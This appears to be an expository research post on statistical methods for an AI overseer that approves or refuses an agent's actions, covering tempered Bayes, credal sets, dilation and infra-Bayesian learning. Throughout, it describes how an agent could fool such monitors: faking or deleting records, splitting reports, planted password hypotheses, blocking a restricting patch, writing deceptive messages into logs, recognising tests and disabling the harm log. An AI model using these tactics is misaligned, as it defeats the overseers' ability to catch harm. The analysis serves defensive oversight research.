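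They then corrupted 20% of the training outcomes in three real datasets. Hölder–Bayes nearly halved the prediction error on two of them. On the third, a California housing dataset, the average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but the error varied greatly across the five data splits, and the probability forecasts got slightly worse.

These tests used contamination that was easy to distinguish from the clean data. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the long-run error stays small if the contamination falls where the fitted model gives low density. If the bad records look as typical as the good ones, their formula estimates the share of contaminated records as zero. An agent that padded its record with ordinary-looking successes, or deleted its failures, would leave no outliers to find.

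A worse problem for an overseer is that a cautious update can treat dangerous errors as bad data. Suppose the pump delivers 990 doses correctly and 10 that are 50 milligrams too high. Squared-error loss gives an average overdose of 0.5 milligrams. A Huber loss with a cutoff of 1 milligram reduces this estimate to about 0.015 because it limits the influence of the ten overdoses. Hölder–Bayes would at least flag them for inspection, so its list of outliers might be more useful than its cleaned-up estimate.

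### Bad priors and planted hypotheses

Giving the data less weight increases the prior's influence, which helps anyone who can choose the prior. With the rigged programming language from the hospital example, a power of 1/2 doubles the average number of test runs needed to reach even odds, from about 560 to about 1,120. With α at 100, no number of runs is likely to be enough, because the data can make up only about 136 of the 762 nats needed.

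The width of the prior can also matter more. In the drug-pump example with a prior width of 10 milligrams, a power of 1/2 lowers the shift's probability from 8% to 1.3%, so the overseer approves the update instead of refusing it.

Tempering helps somewhat against a planted hypothesis. With α at 100, the odds in favor of the planted hypothesis that listed 100 observed response times fall from 10⁹⁴ to 1 to 10⁴⁴ to 1. Keeping the odds from favoring it at all would require an α of about 6, but an overseer would then count any amount of data as no more than about six observations and learn very little.

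Malign hypotheses are harder to deal with. Until one intervenes, it predicts as well as the honest hypothesis, so no choice of power changes the odds between them. Tempering matters only after the malign hypothesis makes a bad prediction. Suppose it starts with a million-to-one lead and gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion, while the honest hypothesis gives it 60%. If the disaster happens, standard Bayesian updating shifts the odds to favor the honest hypothesis. With a power of 1/2, the malign hypothesis still leads by about 41 to 1. Faced with the same choice again, the overseer would put the risk at 1.4% and approve it.

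### What the numbers mean afterwards

Tempering does make it harder for an agent to mislead the overseer by choosing when to stop testing, provided the truth is in the class and the power is fixed. With a power of 1/2, the likelihood ratio has to reach 19², or 361, instead of 19 to raise a false hypothesis from 50% to 95%. The chance of this ever happening is therefore at most 1 in 361, instead of at most 1 in 19.

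But the overseer can now predict which way its own probability will move on average. In the hospital example, it starts with a 1% probability that the program is destructive and expects a suspicious run 10.7% of the time. With a power of 1/2, a suspicious run raises the probability to 2.78% and a clean one lowers it to 0.47%, so the overseer expects its probability after the test to average 0.72%, which is below the 1% it started with. If it bet at its own odds, it would be willing to buy a bet that the program is destructive, even though it would expect to sell the bet back for less after the test.

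The coarsened posterior also depends on whether the overseer processes the data all at once or in batches. With α at 100, 200 observations processed at once count as about 67. If the overseer instead updates on 100, uses the result as its new prior and then updates on the other 100, each batch counts as 50 observations, for a total of 100. The developers must therefore recompute the posterior from the full record every time, or an agent could gain influence by splitting up its reports.

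McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is log loss for some statistical model, apart from its scale and any term that is the same for every hypothesis. Otherwise, they argue, the posterior gives the weights of a randomized decision rule, not degrees of belief. Comparing models by Bayes factors then has no fixed meaning, because adding a constant to one model's loss changes the Bayes factor without changing either posterior.

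The two-coin overseer happens to pass this test at any fixed power. With a power of 1/101, its posterior matches that of a standard Bayesian comparing coins that land heads 49.7% and 50.3% of the time. If the class also includes the fair coin as a third hypothesis, no set of probabilities for single tosses reproduces the tempered posterior exactly.

The overseer's 5% limit was a limit on the probability of harm, so if the posterior is no longer a belief, developers need some other reason to trust the number they compare with the limit. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend judging such updating methods by how well they predict new data. Developers can do this for common, recorded harms, but there may be no such data for rare and irreversible ones.

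## Does replacing one prior with a set of them help?

Tempering keeps one prior and makes the data count for less. An overseer could instead keep ordinary updating and start from many priors at once. In *robust Bayesian analysis*, statisticians repeat a calculation with every prior they consider reasonable and trust a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. In the theory of *imprecise probability*, the belief is the whole set of distributions. A closed, convex set of distributions is called a *credal set*, a name that Kosoy and Pathak trace to Isaac Levi. They credit Peter Walley with the general theory.

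An overseer with a credal set has a range of probabilities for harm instead of a single one. The usual rule is to judge each action by its lowest expected value across the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from a few natural axioms about preferences.

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 19 if it does harm, and refusing it is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of harm, the action has an expected value of

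(1 − p) − 19p = 1 − 20p

which is positive when *p* is below 5%. An overseer with a single estimate of 0.03 values the action at 0.4 and approves it. If its credal set runs from 0.01 to 0.2, the value lies anywhere between 0.8 and −3. The worst case is −3, so it refuses.

The overseer can learn from evidence by applying Bayes' rule to each prior in the set separately. Statisticians call this the *generalized Bayes rule*, which is unrelated to the loss-based updating with a similar name. In the hospital example, suppose the prior probability of a destructive program lies between 0.5% and 3%. One suspicious test run would change that range to 3.9% to 19.8%, while one clean run would instead change it to 0.1% to 0.7%.

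Using a set of priors protects well against wrongful approval. If an insider rigs one prior, or plants a hypothesis in it as a password, any prior in the set that was not tampered with can still lead the overseer to refuse. In the drug-pump example, the probability that the update shifted doses was 4% under the widest prior and 90% under the narrowest, so an overseer that kept both would refuse.

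### How wide should the set be?

An overseer that wanted to assume nothing might include every prior probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, but it would then never learn. After 1,000 clean runs, a prior that started with odds of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of "destructive" still has odds of about 10³⁴⁷ to 1, and the set always contains more extreme priors. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the generalized Bayes rule can't update without prior information, however strong the data. The Geometric rule, one of the main alternatives, has the same defect.

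Narrowing the set solves this. Two clean runs bring the whole range below 5% if the highest prior probability is 50%, and six are enough if it is 99%. But someone has to choose that upper limit, much as they would have to choose a single prior.

Including every model close to a trusted one doesn't avoid the choice either. The brittleness theorems of Owhadi and colleagues imply that fine enough measurements would spread the estimates from such a set over the whole possible range, so the overseer would refuse nearly everything.

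### When evidence widens the range

More evidence can make a credal set less precise. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied cases in which every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for some event. They call this *dilation*.

Suppose the overseer knows that an action has exactly a 3% chance of harm, so its value is 0.4. A rival company sends a coded note that is either red or blue. The overseer gives each color a 50% chance but has no idea how the color relates to harm. A red note means a risk of 0.03/0.5 = 6% if all the harm happens when the note is red, and no risk if it all happens when the note is blue. After a red note, the probability of harm therefore lies anywhere between 0% and 6%, and the worst-case value is −0.2. The same is true after a blue note. The overseer would approve the action without the note but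 would refuse it after seeing either color.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. In this example, the overseer would do better not to open the note.

Dilation occurs only if the overseer thinks the evidence might be linked to the harm. If it knew the color was independent of the harm, the probability would stay at 3%. But it can rarely be sure of their independence when the sender might know something about the action.

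Anyone who can push the upper estimate above 0.05 can block a harmless action in the same way. A rival could also persuade the developers to add a pessimistic prior to the set. If the overseer averaged its priors, giving 1% of the weight to one that put the risk at 20% would raise its estimate only from 3% to 3.2%. With worst-case choice, that prior alone would block the action. Under the generalized Bayes rule, it would still do so even if it had predicted the evidence far worse than the others, because the rule rescales each prior separately and ignores how well each one predicted the evidence.

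Refusals can also do damage. An AI agent might use this attack to block a security patch that would restrict it. Developers can partly guard against this by judging refusal by its worst case too. If refusing the patch left a 10% chance of the same harm, refusal would be worth −1.9, and approval, at −0.2, would be the better choice.

### Descriptions with gaps

*Infra-Bayesianism* combines credal sets with a theory of learning. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said it adds to earlier work on imprecise probability by contributing to the update rule, making a connection to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and addressing problems in which something predicts the agent's choice.

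An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the overseer might observe. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. One might state that every other bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining bits open, which corresponds to the set of all distributions in which every other bit is 0. In oversight, a partial description might be that at most 2% of the programs that pass a certain test do harm, whatever else their authors do. This description doesn't have to predict those authors, so it avoids the grain-of-truth problem.

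The decision procedure works as follows:

1. The overseer gives each partial description a prior weight.
2. For each *policy*, a complete plan of what to do after every possible observation, it finds the lowest expected value that each description allows. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks this worst case.
3. It averages these worst cases using the weights, and follows the policy with the highest average.

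The overseer therefore has two kinds of uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to the descriptions, but not to the possibilities within each description. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*.

This limits how easily a vague fear can block approval. Suppose that under one description the risk of an action is at most 3%, and under another anything might happen after approval. The worst-case values of approving are 0.4 and −19. If the vague description has weight *w*, approval is worth 0.4(1 − *w*) − 19*w*, which is positive as long as *w* is below about 2%. A description under which disaster follows whatever the overseer does has no effect on the choice, because it lowers the value of approving and refusing equally.

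Murphy's choice can depend on the overseer's policy, which matters when an agent has read that policy. Diffractor and Vanessa represent such an agent by a list of environments, each with a fixed guess about what the overseer will do. They add an imaginary rule that gives the overseer infinite reward if the guess is wrong. The worst case then never includes a wrong guess, so the overseer plans as if the agent had predicted it correctly.

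### Keeping account of what didn't happen

The overseer went against its own best plan when it refused after seeing the colored note. Before the note arrived, approving regardless of the note's color was worth 0.4 under every member of the credal set, and every other policy had a lower worst-case value. Diffractor and Vanessa wanted an update rule under which the best plan stays best after the evidence arrives.

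Their solution is to store two things for each member of the set. One is its probabilities, which the overseer doesn't rescale to add up to 1 separately for each member, so a member that predicted the evidence badly has less influence. The other is an *offset*, a record of the value that the plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write a member as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ its scale and *b* the offset. Its value for a reward *f* is

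λ × E[f] + b

where E[f] is the expected reward under μ. When evidence arrives, the overseer keeps only the part of λμ that agrees with it, and adds the expected reward on the branches it has ruled out to *b*. It then rescales the whole set together.

Suppose the note is red and the overseer would have approved the action after a blue one. In each sum below, the second number is the offset:

| Decision after the red note | If all the harm goes with red | If all the harm goes with blue | Worst case |
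|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

The overseer approves, and the note no longer blocks the action. (The formal theory shifts and rescales rewards so that none is negative, which doesn't change the choice.)

The drawback is that the verdict no longer depends only on the risk in the situation at hand. As far as the overseer knows, the risk after a red note could be 6%, which is above the old limit. It still approves because its policy as a whole carries a risk of 3%. Developers could not use this update rule and also keep a strict limit on the risk of each approved action.

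### How fast it can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds on how quickly an agent can learn which partial descriptions to rely on. In each round the agent chooses an action, sees an outcome and calculates its reward. A description maps each action to a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary may pick any distribution in that set, based on everything that has happened so far. A description is true if the adversary always picks from its sets, so several descriptions can be true at once.

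The agent's *regret* is how far its expected total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing a true description from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The agent then does at least about as well, on average, as the most favorable true description guarantees. It can do better if the world is less hostile than the worst case.

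Part of the method works like a prediction market. Each description has a bettor who reliably gains money if the description is true and the market's forecasts stray too far from it. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, which means no bettor can keep winning forever and the forecasts must become accurate. With a million descriptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the total error relative to a true description stays below about 17.5, on a scale where one completely wrong forecast counts as 1. This closely resembles the fixed limit on an ordinary Bayesian's errors.

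Accuracy in this sense isn't enough. Suppose an option is correctly described as having a reward of at least 0.7, its actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the description but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

They prove a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for *robust linear bandits*, in which linear equations connect the descriptions to the possible outcomes. They get the same growth rate for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a finite set of states, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460, before constants. But they don't provide an efficient algorithm.

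### What a computer can do

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of robust linear bandits. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than order √T, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which researchers had already proved that limit.

The result needs strong assumptions. The possible actions and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, and the reward must be linear. Each hypothesis must consist of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome, and the set of solutions must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes.

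The algorithm starts with a small ellipsoid, which represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes that it has learned are possible. It picks the action with the best worst case, counting outcomes far outside the ellipsoid as less of a threat. It repeats that action until the average outcome lies too far outside, then stretches the ellipsoid to include the new average and chooses again. It stretches the ellipsoid only about log T times. The learner may never find out everything the adversary could do, but it doesn't need to learn about possibilities the adversary never uses.

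The problem becomes *NP-hard* under slight generalizations, such as when the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or the equations are slightly more complicated. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for these cases unless P = NP. In them, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The simplex case is a problem for an overseer because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

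These results matter to engineers who hope to build an approximate overseer with its own guarantee, though they wouldn't matter to an ideal overseer with unlimited computing power.

### The first working agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

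In one test, the agent chose between two options. The first paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first option had kept paying more, since an adversary might be luring it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same option. The Bayesians that did worse in their comparison had put all their belief in one corner of the allowed range.

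They also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, where a predictor puts $10 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent won't take a second box containing $1. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy. It followed the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below.

The most relevant test for oversight was a "trap bandit". One option paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for whether its world was risky. These are the results for it and for a Bayesian agent that always chose the option with the highest expected reward:

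| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent that explored by *Thompson sampling*, acting each time on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, did hardly any better with the wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

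The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster without needing a good prior for risk. In mostly safe worlds, though, its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The comparison also gave the Bayesian an extremely wrong prior. The results don't include a Bayesian that started at 50%, which might have been cautious enough, given the size of the loss. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't yet achieve the theoretical guarantee.

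### Outside the class

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 post, gives the most detailed criticism. It concludes that the general guarantees anyone could then prove were "pretty weak", although the theory might be a step towards better ones. The objection is that an agent with low regret under every description in the class can still behave foolishly when something happens that no description explains.

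Suppose an agent behaves sensibly unless good and bad events alternate perfectly from the start, when it always picks a plainly worse action. If its descriptions are all of the simple bandit type, this flaw adds almost nothing to its regret. A Murphy powerful enough to produce the pattern would do more damage by making every event bad, so the agent's worst case never includes the pattern. But a real, non-adversarial environment could easily produce it.

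A richer class helps, and the descriptions in it don't have to be complete. Suppose bad events happen on exactly the days whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, about 61% of days. An agent might have a description that specifies only that good events happen on days divisible by 4 or 9. Murphy could then make at most 67% of days bad. Murphy would gain less from the extra 6% than from tricking the agent into a bad action every day, so an agent with low regret under this description can't have the flaw. An ordinary Bayesian class would need a hypothesis much closer to the full pattern. Nobody knows how rich a class has to be to cover the situations a real agent would meet.

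Even the best policy for a given prior can go wrong. In another example from the post, an agent's observations repeatedly contain messages in Morse code promising a long run of good events if it keeps taking an action that leaves it worse off until a certain day. The promises are false, but if the only descriptions that predict such messages also make them true, the agent believes each new promise and can keep taking the action for much of its life. An AI agent under oversight could write similar messages into its logs.

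This example needs a contrived prior, and a prior that favors simple descriptions might prevent it. But the same may be true of ordinary Bayesian prediction. The post reports a 2011 proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a universal prior learns to predict the even bits of a sequence if they are always the same, even when the odd bits follow no computable pattern. So ordinary Bayesian prediction can learn at least one simple regularity in a world it can't fully describe. It was still an open question whether it can do so when the even bits are partly random.

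The post also describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything it can't explain to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops, it decides that Murphy is trying to trick it into touching the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The two pieces of luck together are worth more than avoiding a burn, so no trick could explain them. None of the agent's descriptions fits, so it has no plan for this case and may touch the stove.

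One proposed remedy is to add descriptions under which unexplained events cause no more than a certain average loss. The post argues that this limit is hard to define. A limit over any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, while a limit over the agent's whole life could be impossible to test until much of that life was over. Appel and Kosoy's later bounds don't resolve these objections, because they compare the agent only with true descriptions.

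### One true promise

The main gain for an overseer is that the guarantee now requires only one true and usefully strong partial description of the world, instead of a complete and correct model.

Even a very weak description gives some protection. One example is "anything might happen after approval, and refusing is worth 0", which is true of any agent as long as refusing really is safe. The best guarantee under this description is 0, so an overseer with low regret under it can't lose much in total. The overseer has only two options, approving and refusing, and Kosoy and Pathak note that existing algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve regret of order √T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is a total loss of about 2,000 over 10,000 decisions, or roughly 100 harmful actions. The earlier overseer that predicted harm from past frequencies approved 500 harmful actions over the same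 period. The √T bound holds even if the agent chooses its action after seeing the verdict, which was enough to defeat the randomized forecasts.

A hundred harmful actions is still too many if any of them is irreversible. According to the 2023 post, neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of traps, which are actions whose consequences nobody can undo. If one of two doors leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent doesn't know which, no policy has low regret in both possible worlds. The optimism of Kosoy and Pathak's learner would also be dangerous here. It assumes the worst only about the kinds of outcome it has learned are possible and doesn't guard against other kinds until it sees them, so an agent that had never committed sabotage would look safe to it.

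The learner must also be able to calculate its reward from what it observes. If an agent disables the harm log, the overseer's regret can appear very low while people are being harmed.

To approve anything with confidence, the overseer needs a stronger description, such as the one under which at most 2% of the programs that pass a test are harmful. That description is false if an agent's program recognizes the test, and the guarantee then holds only for whatever weaker description is still true.

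Developers must also decide whether to give the descriptions weights. With weights, the overseer can learn to ignore a description that wrongly predicts harm, but an insider can again plant one that predicts the agent will send a password and that its actions will be safe. This description gains weight as the agent sends the password, and keeps it until the harm begins. Without weights, one cautious description is enough to stop that attack, but a planted description that falsely predicts harm can block every action.
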